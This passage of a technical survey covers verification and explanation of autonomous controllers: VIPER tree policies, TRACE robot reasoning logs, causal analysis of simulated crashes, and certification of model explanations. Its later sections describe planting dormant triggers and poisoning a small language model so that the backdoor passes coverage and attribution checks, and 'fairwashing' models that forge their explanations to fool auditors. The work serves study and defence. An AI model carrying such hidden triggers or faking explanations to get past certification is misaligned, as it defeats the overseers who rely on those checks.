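An older approach uses a decision tree as the controller itself. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a neural network and then discards the network. VIPER was designed to make verification easier, since software can check a tree much faster than a network.

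VIPER first trains an ordinary surrogate, a tree fitted to the network's recorded actions, and runs it in the environment. The tree makes mistakes and reaches new states, so VIPER adds those states to the records, with the actions the network would have taken there, and trains a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

It also gives more weight to states where a mistake is costly. If *V*(*s*) is the total reward that the network can expect from state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total if it first takes action *a*, then

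weight(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − the lowest *Q*(*s*, *a*) of any action *a*

When every action is about equally good, the weight is close to zero. This weighting corrects a flaw in the agreement rate, the usual fidelity score for surrogates. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which one policy agrees with the expert at nearly every step but gets no reward, because its only mistake is at the one step that matters. Another policy disagrees at nearly every step and gets almost the maximum reward.

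The weighting produces much smaller trees. For the video game Pong, VIPER achieved a perfect score with 769 nodes, while the method it builds on needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that VIPER's trees are still larger than necessary for their performance. Bastani and colleagues also checked how far the game's state could change without altering the chosen action. With the tree, the check took under three seconds per state. With a comparable neural network, it took between 12 and 649 seconds for each of four states and was unfinished after an hour for the fifth.

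*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that deep VIPER trees may be too big for a person to work through, even when software can verify them. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly lower than the neural network.

Like a shield, the proofs depend on a model. Bastani and colleagues had no model of how Pong behaves, so they could not prove that the 769-node tree never loses. They proved that a three-node tree keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, but only for ten time steps and with simplified equations of motion.

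Bastani and colleagues could attempt a full proof for a simplified version of Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests, but a program for checking logical formulas found a case in which it loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss it. The researchers examined the case by hand and found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added one question at the top of the tree to handle that region, ran the check again, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not lose in that case, but they could not rule out that it would lose in others.

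This is better evidence than a node count that the tree is readable, because somebody used the tree to correct a fault. However, it is a single case in a toy game, and the people who made the repair had also designed the method. They found the fault with the checking program rather than by reading the 31 nodes, and then used the tree to see where to make the change.

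## Recording the reasons for each decision

A decision tree describes what a shield or controller would do in any state. After an accident, investigators need to know why the machine acted as it did at one particular moment. Suppose a warehouse robot stops without warning and a worker walks into it. If the robot saved only its commands, nobody can tell whether it stopped because of the worker, a shadow or a software fault.

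*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) starts from this case and proposes that the robot record its reasons as it works. Its system, TRACE (Transparent Reasoning Architecture for Credible Execution), comes with three explanation scores that rate the record. TRACE flags differences between the robot's intended and actual actions, but it has no backup controller to take over, so it isn't a form of runtime assurance.

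### From a laser scan to a log entry

TRACE divides decision-making into four layers, and each layer adds to the log:

1. *Semantic perception* turns sensor data into a list of objects. Each entry gives the object's type and position, the system's confidence, and the evidence, meaning which sensors detected the object, in which region, and how much each contributed.
2. *Belief reasoning* infers what the sensors cannot observe directly, such as whether an aisle is blocked. It stores these inferences as a graph, with arrows from the evidence to the conclusions and a probability for each arrow.
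3. *Action synthesis* chooses an action. It logs the choice, the alternatives, the rationale, and the conditions under which it would have chosen differently.
4. *Execution verification* compares the robot's behaviour with the command and saves the whole record with a timestamp.

Neural networks can work inside these layers, for instance to recognise pedestrians, but the software has to expose its intermediate results. A network such as DAVE-2, which converts a camera image directly into a steering angle, has no list of alternatives to log.

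In Temel's example, the robot detects a worker 1.5 m away and stops. The log records the reason as a pedestrian at 1.5 m with a collision risk of 0.70. It also records that the robot would have slowed down if the distance had been at least 2 m, and would have continued if the risk had been below 0.2. The chain of evidence starts with the laser scan, followed by a cluster of points, the classification as a pedestrian, the distance, the risk and the stop.

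An investigator can check each step in this chain. If video footage showed that the worker was 4 m away, the error would be in the distance estimate or earlier, and the rule for stopping might be fine. The two alternative conditions are less helpful because they can both be true at the same time. If a worker is 3 m away and walking away, the investigator can't tell from the log whether the robot would have slowed down or continued.

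### Three scores for a log

Evidence traceability is the share of the factors behind a decision *d* that the log links to a sensor reading:

*ET*(*d*) = (factors in *d* with a documented chain to a sensor reading) / (all factors in *d*)

If four factors influenced the stop and the log links three of them to the sensors, the score is 75%. Temel also defines a partial version that gives credit for incomplete chains, so a factor with two of its three links documented counts as two-thirds.

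Temporal continuity measures how much of a period the log covers:

*TC* = 1 − (total length of the gaps in the log) / (length of the period)

Decision reconstructability is a yes-or-no test of each decision:

*DR*(*d*) = 1 if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the rationale; otherwise 0

The overall score is the percentage of decisions that pass.

Continuity weights every moment equally. A 50-second log with half a second missing has 99% continuity, whether the robot was alone in an aisle or about to hit someone during the gap. Gaps may be more likely when a collision is imminent, since Temel attributes them to records that took too long to write when the system was busy.

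### Fifty seconds in a simulated warehouse

Temel tested TRACE on a simulated robot in a 50 by 30 m warehouse. The robot made ten decisions a second in five scenarios of 100 decision cycles each, so the whole test covers 50 seconds of operation. The last row of the table gives the headline results, and the row above it gives the plain average of the five scenarios.

| Scenario | Evidence traceability | Temporal continuity | Decision reconstructability |
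|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path | 96.4% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Pedestrian crossing at medium distance | 99.0% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Pedestrian within 2 m | 99.5% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Several pedestrians | 98.3% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Forklift on a collision course | 100% | 99% | 98.8% |
| Average of the five | 98.6% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Reported overall | 98.6% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

The continuity figures are inconsistent. A score of 99.0% means five missing records in 500, which is the number Temel gives, but the scenarios contain only one missing record.

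A bigger problem is that Temel's reconstructability figures disagree. The reported score is 98.1%, but Temel also reports that 23 of the 500 records were not fully reconstructable, which would make the score 95.4%. The two figures may measure different things. The simulation cut off the rationale in 2% of cycles and failed to generate the alternative conditions in another 2.5%, so about 22 failures would be expected in total. But the formula doesn't require the alternative conditions, and the cut-off rationales alone would give a score of about 98%. Even then, 500 yes-or-no results can't produce 98.1%, since 490 passes make 98.0% and 491 make 98.2%. Similarly, 100 such results can't produce 96.6%. Partial credit could explain the decimals, but the formula doesn't allow any.

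Correcting the arithmetic would not make the scores much more informative, because they largely reflect failure rates that Temel chose. Besides the two failures above, the simulation corrupted 3% of the evidence links and lost 2% of the arrows in the belief graph. If it had cut off 10% of the rationales, reconstructability would have dropped to about 90% without any change to the software. The test shows that the log degrades gracefully when parts of it fail, but not how often they would fail on a real robot.

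The comparison with other methods is weaker still. Temel estimates that LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods, would score 25–35% on evidence traceability and 0% on continuity. Temel based these figures on a judgement of what the methods are designed to do, without running them in the warehouse. They score zero on continuity mostly because nobody attached a log to them; a robot that saved a SHAP attribution with every command would have no gaps. An ordinary event log, like those many robots already keep, would have been a fairer comparison.

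### A complete record can be wrong

The three scores depend on whether entries and links are present, regardless of whether they are accurate. A program that logged "stop", "continue" and "pedestrian ahead" in every cycle, whatever the robot did, would score 100% on continuity and reconstructability. If it also logged a link to the latest laser scan, it would score 100% on evidence traceability too.

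A faithful log can also contain errors. If the perception network mistakes a stack of boxes for a worker, TRACE will record a pedestrian at 1.5 m, with a complete chain back to the laser scan. The chain identifies the data the network used but doesn't explain why the network detected a person in it. To find out why, an investigator would still need an attribution or some other explanation of the network.

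Temel acknowledges that the scores don't show whether investigators would find the records useful, and plans user studies and trials on physical robots. In simulation, logging took about 0.12 of the 100 milliseconds available per cycle, or roughly 0.1% (Temel reports 1%), so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle if physical robots perform similarly.

Storing the records is harder. Temel calculates that 100,000 robots recording 2–5 KB per cycle would produce more than 30 petabytes in six months, the retention period the paper takes from the EU AI Act. Temel proposes keeping full records for 24 hours, and after that only for decisions the software has flagged, with summaries of the rest. If a worker reported an injury two days later, the full record might be gone unless the software had already flagged the decision. The reported scores apply to the full log, before any of this trimming.

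### Decisions that carry their assumptions

Recorded reasons help investigators after the event, but they could also be useful while there is still time to change the decision. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) propose this for mobile phone networks, where several AI controllers may soon adjust the same equipment. They are concerned that the controllers could make decisions that are reasonable individually but bad in combination.

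In the paper's example, an energy-saving controller decides to switch off a carrier, a band of radio frequencies that serves phones, because traffic is low, the remaining capacity is sufficient, and no other controller needs the carrier. Before the switch-off takes effect, a second controller predicts a surge in demand. The first controller's decision was correct when it was made, but the conditions behind it no longer hold.

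Belter and Głąbowski would therefore attach those conditions to the decision:

decision = (action, assumptions, dependencies)

The dependencies are the resources, constraints and other controllers that the decision relies on. A runtime layer between the controllers and the network then applies a test that can change its result over time:

decision is valid at time *t* if the network's state at *t* satisfies the assumptions, and the dependencies at *t* are close enough to those recorded

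If the test fails, the layer can modify, delay or reject the action, or reverse it if it has already happened. In the example, it reduces the carrier's power instead of switching it off, which saves some energy and keeps the carrier available. The choice depends partly on which controller has priority, and here continuity of service outranks saving energy.

The test would have to be quick, because some of these control loops take between 10 milliseconds and one second, including deciding and acting. When time runs out, the layer rejects the lower-priority action and lets the other proceed. Rejecting an action is a reasonable default for a carrier, which stays on, but it would be less suitable for a moving car, which needs a different command instead.

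### What an explanation can add to the list

A neural network does not come with a list of its assumptions, so Belter and Głąbowski would assemble one from four sources. Operators can write down fixed limits, such as a maximum traffic level. The layer can record the network's state when the controller made its decision. It can also build a profile of the conditions in which similar decisions turned out well or badly. The fourth source is explanation methods.

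An attribution could indicate which conditions to watch. Suppose it gives current traffic 70% of the credit for the switch-off, the time of day 25% and the outdoor temperature 5%. The layer would then monitor traffic closely and could probably ignore the temperature. An estimate of the controller's uncertainty could add the range in which its decisions are reliable, for example only when traffic is below 40% of capacity.

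Belter and Głąbowski rate this source as "partial" because it can identify important inputs and approximate ranges but can't provide a complete set of conditions. The rating is reasonable, because a 70% share for traffic doesn't show how far traffic can rise before the switch-off becomes a mistake, and an attribution covers only what the controller took into account. If the controller has no information about a football match about to start nearby, the match gets no share, however much it matters. Only an assumption from outside the controller, such as an operator's rule about large events, would cover it. If the attribution has low fidelity, the layer may also watch the wrong input.

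When the list is incomplete, the layer can treat a decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same. This is cautious, but traffic on a phone network changes constantly, so nearly every decision would expire immediately unless someone decided how much change to tolerate. The formula's "close enough" doesn't specify that amount.

The proposal resembles the monitors that Ruchkin and colleagues planned for an underwater vehicle, but those monitors check the assumptions of a safety proof. A decision on the phone network could satisfy every listed assumption and still cause an outage, because there is no proof that those assumptions are sufficient to prevent one. Belter and Głąbowski present no implementation or experiment. They use the carrier example only as an illustration and leave measurements of speed and effectiveness to future work.

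### Finding a cause by running the crash again

A log and a list of assumptions both contain reasons, but neither establishes that those reasons affected the outcome. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, test this directly by taking a simulated car that has crashed into an obstacle, removing some of the obstacles from the track, and running the simulation again. They treat the neural network that drives the car as a black box throughout.

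Asking whether the crash would have happened without a given obstacle isn't enough to establish whether that obstacle was a cause. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest. If one match is enough to start the fire, the forest would still have burned had only one of them dropped a match, so this test counts neither arsonist as a cause.

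Yaacov and colleagues therefore define two kinds of explanation:

- *Sufficient:* a set of obstacles that, on an otherwise empty track, makes the car crash in the same way. No smaller set within it does so.
- *Necessary:* a set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene means that the car no longer crashes in the same way. Removing any smaller set within it is not enough.

For the forest fire, each match alone is a sufficient explanation, and the two matches together are the necessary one. In one simulated crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were sufficient, and so were obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 did not change the outcome, because obstacle 1 could take its place, but removing both did. An engineer needs a sufficient set to reproduce the crash and a necessary set to learn how it could have been avoided.

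"In the same way" usually means that the car hits the same obstacle. This matters because removing an obstacle can move the crash to another part of the track, as happened in one scene described by Elimelech and colleagues. They also exclude obstacles that the car's sensors never detected, since these cannot have influenced the network. In a test on 32 crashes, a few obstacles were usually enough to reproduce the failure. Even in scenes with 15 obstacles, the median size of the smallest sufficient set was three.

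Finding a necessary set by brute force can take a very large number of simulations. With 19 obstacles, there are 262,144 ways to choose which of them to remove, even if the one the car hits has to stay. (It stays because removing it would prevent that crash trivially.) Yaacov and colleagues start with 50 random trials and use them to estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (size of the smallest necessary set that contains the obstacle)

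An obstacle's responsibility is 1 if removing it alone prevents the crash, and ½ if another obstacle must be removed with it. The program removes obstacles in order of estimated responsibility until the outcome changes, then looks for a smaller set among those it removed. A poor estimate slows the search but doesn't make its result wrong.

### How well the tests worked

Yaacov and colleagues generated 1,500 crashes on 15 kinds of track in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and the more demanding MetaDrive. For every kind of track and number of obstacles, their method needed fewer runs on average than a search that tried small sets first, with reductions ranging from about 5% to 78%.

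They then used the necessary sets to look for a small change to each scene that would avoid the crash. The program used a third of its simulation runs to find necessary sets and the rest to try moving only the obstacles in them. They compared this method with random changes to the scene and with DeCaF, an earlier tool that learns from previous runs which changes are likely to work.

In LiteRacer, random changes also succeeded every time, so the causal analysis did not improve the success rate. It made more difference in MetaDrive. With 200 runs per crash on a straight road, the method avoided 80% of crashes, compared with 44% for random changes and 36% for DeCaF. On a curved road, the figures were 89%, 80% and 68%. The method's changes were also smaller than DeCaF's in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, where all three methods found a solution.

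Yaacov and colleagues describe their goal as a similar scene in which the car succeeds, but their formal definition of "avoided" requires only that the original failure not occur. A car that misses obstacle 6 and hits obstacle 8 meets this definition, so some of the successes may be different crashes.

The sufficient sets have a similar limitation. The paper's introduction describes them as causing a failure even if everything else in the scene changes, but the test only removes the other obstacles. Moving one of those obstacles into the car's path could divert the car before it reached the crash site. VeriX proved that its explanations of runway images held for every permitted change to the other pixels.

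Removing an obstacle is also a drastic change, and it can make very different obstacles look equally important. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, move obstacles instead. A set of conditions is a cause, in their definition, if the conditions and the crash both occurred, changing those conditions alone would have changed the outcome, and no part of the set would have done so with a smaller change. An obstacle's responsibility is now

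responsibility = 1 / (1 + *d*)

where *d* measures how far the scene has to change. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles changed the outcome, so all five had a responsibility of 1. When the program moved them instead, their estimated scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.90. These correspond to changes of about 1.8 and 0.1, so a small nudge to one obstacle would have been enough, while another had to move much further. The three highest scores belonged to the three obstacles that could reproduce the crash by themselves.

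All of these tests depend on replaying the crash. The simulations assume that the same scene always produces the same drive, and the obstacles stand still. A real accident involves people who react and sensors that behave slightly differently each time, so investigators would need an accurate simulator and many runs of each version. The tests also consider only obstacles as causes. If a car can't steer between two parked vans, its controller has a fault, and identifying the vans that exposed it is only the first step in repairing it.

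### A logged reason against a tested cause

The same kind of test could check TRACE's log. Suppose the robot that stopped for a worker at 1.5 m also had a pallet directly in front of it, and the log mentioned only the worker. If the robot still stopped in a rerun without the worker, the worker and the pallet would be like the two matches. The logged reason would be true, but anyone who concluded from it that the robot would have driven on if the worker hadn't been there would be wrong.

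Or suppose that a software fault made the robot stop whenever its camera failed, and the camera failed as the worker walked past. The log could still list the worker as the reason. In reruns, the robot would stop if the camera failed with no worker there, and keep going if the camera worked and everyone was at a safe distance, suggesting that the camera failure caused the stop. In both cases, the record would get full marks for reconstructability under TRACE.

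A rerun needs a record of the original scene, but TRACE's log may be too small to hold one. Each 2–5 KB record can hold a list of objects and their positions, but not an ordinary camera image as well. Investigators could place a worker at 1.5 m in a simulator and test what the robot did with that information. They could not test whether the network was right to detect a worker unless the robot had saved the sensor data elsewhere.

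The alternative conditions in the log are the easiest part to test because each one is a prediction. According to the log, the robot would have slowed down if the worker had been at least 2 m away. An engineer can test this by moving the worker to 2.1 m and running the simulation again. Moving the worker would also change the collision risk, which editing the distance in the log would not. The share of such predictions that came true would measure the log's accuracy, which none of TRACE's three scores measures.

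## Certifying explanations as well as predictions

A controller's test results can stay the same while the inputs it relies on change. A car might steer by the lane markings before retraining and by the kerb afterwards, and do equally well on any street that has both. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, therefore argue that a certificate should cover a model's explanations as well as its predictions. They prove that tests of predictions can miss a dangerous fault, and propose a second test that compares the model's sensitivities with a reference.

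### The competence envelope

The preprint defines the competence envelope as the set of operating conditions in which the predictions and the explanations are both good enough. With ω for the conditions, *R* for the reliability of the predictions and *F* for the fidelity of the explanations:

envelope = all ω for which *R*(ω) ≥ *r*₀ and *F*(ω) ≥ *f*₀

The designer chooses the two limits. Unlike a safety envelope, this envelope consists of circumstances, such as the season or the amount of training data, and involves no backup controller.

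Four stresses can push a system out of it:

- *Drift:* another name for distribution shift.
- *Scarcity:* there are few training examples, or their labels are unreliable.
- *Contamination:* someone has tampered with the data, or a sensor has corrupted them.
- *Limited resources:* the model runs on weak or damaged hardware, for instance in a compressed version.

For reliability, Shakhovska and colleagues use conformal prediction, as in the taxiing shields, to produce a set of possible answers. Each calibration example gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the model will later include every answer to which it gives a probability of at least 30%. An 80–20 split between two answers then produces a set of one, and a 60–40 split a set of two. Coverage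 is the share of sets that contain the correct answer. It should be about 90% while new data resemble the calibration data, and the envelope requires at least 88%. (A set of two in a two-answer task is always correct and tells the user nothing, so high coverage can hide a useless model.)

Fidelity compares two profiles. A profile lists how sensitive the model's output is, on average, to each input. If φ is the current profile and φ₀ the reference:

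*F* = 1 − *D*(φ, φ₀) = φ·φ₀ / (‖φ‖ ‖φ₀‖)

Here *D* is the cosine distance, so *F* is 1 when the two profiles have the same proportions and 0 when they have no inputs in common. In the experiments, *F* must be at least 0.80.

This differs from fidelity in the earlier sense, *F*, which measures how closely the model matches a reference. A perfectly accurate explanation of a changed model will therefore have a low *F*. Shakhovska and colleagues take it as given that the explanations of their linear models are accurate, because the inputs' shares add up almost exactly to the output. That check proves little by itself, since the shares would still add up if someone swapped two of them. But for a weighted sum, anyone can confirm the shares by reading the weights.

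### Two controllers that pass the same tests

The toy controller from the first section is enough to prove the separation theorem. Give it a fourth input *v*, a glare reading between 0 and 1. The sound controller ignores glare, and a faulty one subtracts it:

sound: brake = 0.7 × closeness + 0.2 × speed + 0.1 × rain

faulty: brake = 0.7 × closeness + 0.2 × speed + 0.1 × rain − *W* × *v*, with *W* = 1

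Engineers certify both controllers indoors, where *v* is always 0.

1. When *v* is 0, the extra term is 0 whatever the value of *W*. The two controllers therefore produce the same output in every certification scene.
2. A prediction test uses only the certification inputs, the correct answers and the outputs. All of these are the same for both controllers, so accuracy, coverage and every other such test must agree too. Nobody can use them to tell the controllers apart better than by guessing.
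3. The sensitivities differ. Ignoring signs, the sound controller's profile is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0) and the faulty one's is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 1). With the sound profile as the reference, the faulty controller's *F* is 0.54/√(0.54 × 1.54), or about 0.59. A larger *W* brings it as close to 0 as anyone likes.
4. Outdoors, *v* can reach 1. At full speed on a dry day, with an obstacle directly ahead, the sound controller's output is 0.9 and the faulty one's is −0.1, which means no braking.

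The loss of accuracy can be large. Suppose both controllers correctly decide whether to brake hard in 95% of indoor scenes, that full glare occurs in 30% of outdoor scenes, and that hard braking is correct in half of those. The sound controller is still right 95% of the time outdoors. The faulty one never brakes hard in glare, so its outdoor accuracy falls to 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% = 81.5%.

Shakhovska and colleagues ran a similar check on a synthetic classification problem, with an added column of zeros and a planted weight of 8. Both models had 82.4% accuracy and 88.2% coverage during certification. Once the extra input became active, the compromised model's accuracy fell to 40.9%. Its *F* was 0.19. In practice, the inactive input could be a hidden trigger planted by an attacker, a misleading cue that is rare in the training data, or a sensor channel that responds only under stress.

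### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that such a pair of models can exist, but Shakhovska and colleagues state that it doesn't show such pairs are typical. It applies only to tests computed from the certification data, so it doesn't cover monitors that check inputs during use or monitors that read the network's internal signals.

It also leaves out the simplest remedy, which is to try another input. A tester who sets *v* to 1 will see the braking disappear without reading any of the model's weights. The tester can also measure the sensitivity from outside, because raising *v* from 0 to 0.01 changes the output by 0.01, a ratio of 1. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that, within the theorem's limits on information, nobody can certify a model against this fault before deployment if the supplier hides its internals. They recommend audits at the supplier and similar arrangements.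 But those limits don't apply to a customer who can send the model any input. The theorem is at least as much about the difference between tested and untested inputs as about the difference between predictions and explanations.

Reading the weights of a weighted sum has a practical advantage because it checks every input at once, whereas a tester has to think of glare before testing for it. However, an engineer could also notice from the certification data that *v* never varied, and then demand outdoor tests or have a monitor call the backup controller whenever *v* rises above 0.

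Shakhovska and colleagues also state an approximate version of their theorem for an input that is nearly always inactive. They claim that if the input's variance is at most ε², every prediction test gives almost the same result for both models. The difference vanishes as ε shrinks, they say, but the gap in fidelity remains. In their simulation, coverage differed by less than 0.005 for ε up to 0.1, and the fidelity gap stayed near 0.4. They describe a proof that uses a continuity bound, but their supplement contains proofs only of the exact theorem, its corollaries and the shape of the envelope.

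The claim is plausible for overall accuracy, but it can't hold for *every* prediction test. If 1% of certification scenes have full glare, ε is about 0.1 and the faulty controller's overall accuracy drops from 95% to 94.55%, too little to notice in 1,000 scenes. But accuracy in glare alone is also a prediction test, and it would be 50% for the faulty controller and 95% for the other, however rare glare was. With ten such scenes in 1,000, the faulty controller would get about five wrong, and an engineer who looked at them separately would probably notice.

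### A fault that sensitivities also miss

The faulty controller above responds to glare in proportion, so its sensitivity is the same everywhere and is visible even at *v* = 0. Neural networks can respond in other ways, and many consist largely of units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Suppose the faulty controller instead subtracts

*W* × max(0, *v* − 0.5), with *W* = 2

At *v* = 0 this term is zero, and a small change in *v* leaves it at zero. At *v* = 1 it is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as before. For a car at full speed on a dry day, with an obstacle directly ahead, the three controllers compare as follows:

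| Controller | Output at *v* = 0 | Sensitivity to *v* at *v* = 0 | *F*, measured at *v* = 0 | Output at *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| Fault in proportion to glare | 0.9 | 1 | 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Fault above a threshold | 0.9 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.1 |

The third controller passes both the prediction test and the explanation test, then fails to brake.

Shakhovska and colleagues partly address this problem. Their supplement averages the sensitivities over reference inputs "charging every coordinate", meaning that no input stays inactive. If the reference inputs spread *v* evenly between 0 and 1, half of them lie above the threshold, where the sensitivity is 2. The average is then 1, and *F* falls to 0.59 again. But values of *v* between 0 and 0.4 seem to meet the same requirement and would miss the fault. If the reference inputs do go beyond 0.5, the sensitivities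 reveal the fault, but a tester could also find it by running the controller on those same inputs and watching the braking weaken.

They ran into the same difficulty in one of their own experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely, and planted a trigger phrase in some of the training messages for one class. When a fifth of that class's training messages contained the phrase, adding it to messages of the other class made the model misclassify 99% of them, compared with 39% before the poisoning. Coverage on clean messages stayed at 88–90%, and the attributions on those messages didn't reveal the trigger either. They report this as a boundary case and say the theorem does not guarantee that every audit of explanations will find every dormant fault.

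If the controller is small enough, a verification program like the one VeriX uses could catch the threshold fault by checking every value of *v* between 0 and 1 instead of a sample.

### A reference that someone has to trust

The certificate is reliable only if its reference profile is sound. Suppose the reference came from the badly trained controller in the first section, with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for closeness, speed and rain. An exact copy of that controller would have an *F* of 1 but would still barely brake for an obstacle on a dry day. If an engineer then restored the correct weights, *F* would drop to 0.18/0.54, or 0.33, and the corrected controller would fail certification.

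The cosine also does not measure overall size. A controller with every weight cut to a tenth would hardly brake, but its *F* would still be 1. A prediction test would detect this, which is a good reason to require both certificates.

Someone could also forge a profile. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that for any classifier, someone can build another that gives the same answers on all realistic data, and can control its explanations almost completely. A bank could use such a model to decide mainly by gender while the explanations pointed to the applicant's finances. The result anticipates part of the separation theorem, which also involves models that agree on the data but differ in their explanations. It also undermines the proposed remedy, because a dishonest supplier could build a model to match the reference. The paper proposes modified explanation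 methods that are harder to manipulate.

### What the experiments measured

Most of the experiments use text. One dataset has 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war, and the task is to separate the most forwarded third from the least forwarded. The other has 36,642 Reddit posts about climate, divided similarly by engagement. The main model is a weighted sum of 6,000 short character patterns. Shakhovska and colleagues trained it on early data (January 2026 for Telegram and 2019 for Reddit) and tested it on later data.

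These are some of the Telegram results:

| Test month | Training messages | Coverage | *F* | Accuracy | Inside the envelope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,000 | 95.3% | 0.87 | 86.7% | Yes |
| January | 1,200 | 92.6% | 0.76 | 79.1% | No |
| January | 300 | 90.6% | 0.67 | 72.4% | No |
| February | 4,000 | 89.1% | 0.87 | 76.3% | Yes |
| May | 4,000 | 81.0% | 0.87 | 66.3% | No |

Coverage fell over time, and *F* fell when training data were scarce, so Shakhovska and colleagues argue that each certificate catches failures the other misses. Under the limits they set, 4 of the 25 published combinations of month and training size are inside the envelope for Telegram, and 2 of 25 for Reddit.

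However, being inside is a poor guide to accuracy. The January model with 1,200 messages is outside, but it is right more often than the February model with 4,000, which is inside and gets nearly a quarter of its answers wrong. The January coverage also climbs to 95.3%, although it should stay close to 90% however much data the model trained on. An overlap between the training and test messages would explain this, and then part of the drop after January would not be drift.

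The contamination test is the most relevant to security. An attacker plants a rare cue in some widely forwarded training messages, then adds it to other messages. In the strongest attack, the model misread 88% of those other messages as widely forwarded, up from 28%. Coverage stayed at 90%, and validation accuracy rose from 73% to 89% because the cue made the poisoned task easier. *F* fell from 0.90 to 0.82, and Shakhovska and colleagues present it as the only measurement that tracked the attack. But 0.82 is above their limit of 0.80, so the model is certified even after the strongest attack.

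In the limited-resources test, removing the smallest 70% of the model's weights lowered *F* to 0.74 while coverage was still 88%. The certificate would therefore reject a compressed model that still met its coverage target and accept a poisoned model. A stricter limit would reject the poisoned model but also more models that work.

### When the model declines to answer

Correct answers are seldom available once a model is in use, so Shakhovska and colleagues propose a monitor that doesn't need them. It combines three signals: how easily a separate classifier can distinguish new inputs from the original ones, how far the attribution profile has moved from its reference, and how uncertain the model's predictions are. If the combined risk is too high, the model abstains. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) calls this approach selective prediction, in which a model passes the cases it is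 likely to get wrong to a person, a more powerful model or further data collection.

Shakhovska and colleagues write that the monitor "anticipates deployment error up to six years ahead", with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means that two quantities always rise and fall together. The 0.90 comes from five yearly readings on Reddit, from 2019 to 2023, so the last is four years after training. Each reading is paired with the error in the same year, so the monitor tracked the error but did not forecast it.

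With only five points, a correlation of 0.90 means that one neighbouring pair is out of order, and a random order would do at least as well about one time in 24. The error rose every year, so the year alone has a correlation of 1 with it, which is better than the monitor's. On Telegram the correlation was 0.60, and the monitor's reading fell slightly after March while the error rose from 27.5% to 34.6%.

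Explanation drift appears to have played no part in this result, because the published readings measure only the model's uncertainty. The profile could not have helped, because it comes from the weights, which don't change while the model is in use. In the published grids, *F* depends on the amount of training data and is identical in every period.

The reported 28% cut in error also comes from Reddit, where the model refused half of the posts. Its error was 32.4% on all posts and 23.4% on the half it answered. These figures imply an error of 41.4% on the refused half, so the model did tend to refuse harder posts. When it refused only 30%, the error fell to 26.9%, a cut of 17%. On Telegram, refusing half of the messages cut the error by 35%.

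Somebody has to handle the cases an AI refuses, and the refusal can affect how well they do it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, a 2025 study with clinicians, tested the usual assumption that people behave as if there were no AI when it withholds a prediction, and found that it did not hold. Selective prediction reduced the harm from wrong AI advice overall, but clinicians missed more positive cases.

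### Whether explanations change before predictions fail

A frozen model's explanations can drift if they record each input's share in the output instead of its weight. *Explanation Shift* (2023) gives an example in which the model adds two inputs. At first, one lies between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2, and then the two ranges swap. The predictions have the same distribution as before, but the input that had the smaller share now has the larger one. This would set off an alarm based on shares, which would be a false alarm if the correct answer were still the sum.

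Such an alarm is useful only if the explanation changes before the predictions fail. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) explains when this can happen. Suppose a car can find its lane from either the markings or the kerb. If the markings wear away, the car begins to rely on the kerb and still steers correctly. This change in the explanation gives a warning before the kerb disappears too. A car without a second cue gives no such warning.

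They tested this idea on models that classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. The main signal measured how much weight the explanation had lost on the kinds of edge that originally mattered, and the event to predict was a collapse in conformal coverage. Each kind of change had 30 runs:

- *Gradual changes:* the signal gave a median warning of 8 to 13 time steps in three cases but came 14 steps late in the fourth. After they added a second signal, which they chose after seeing this failure, the warnings ranged from 8 to 14.5 steps.
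- *Sudden change:* there was no advance warning.
- *More background edges:* coverage collapsed in all 30 runs, and the main signal raised no alarm in any of them. The second signal caught 29.

How early the warning came depended on whether the model could use a second cue. Eighteen of the 30 models could still classify well without the pattern that disappeared first, and when that pattern's nodes were removed, these models gave a median warning of 29 steps. For the other 12, the signal typically came 3.5 steps late. On real Bitcoin transactions, the main signal came 27 steps before a staged change caused harm, with no false alarms in 15 control runs. It missed the one real event, the sudden shutdown of a darknet market, in all 15 runs.

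Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found that explanations can also stay the same while a model gets worse. They added noise to the inputs of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. On synthetic data, the model's ability to rank positive cases above negative ones fell from about 95% to 85%, but its five most important inputs and their order did not change. They recommend combining attributions with other monitors, but concede that this could cause more false alarms.

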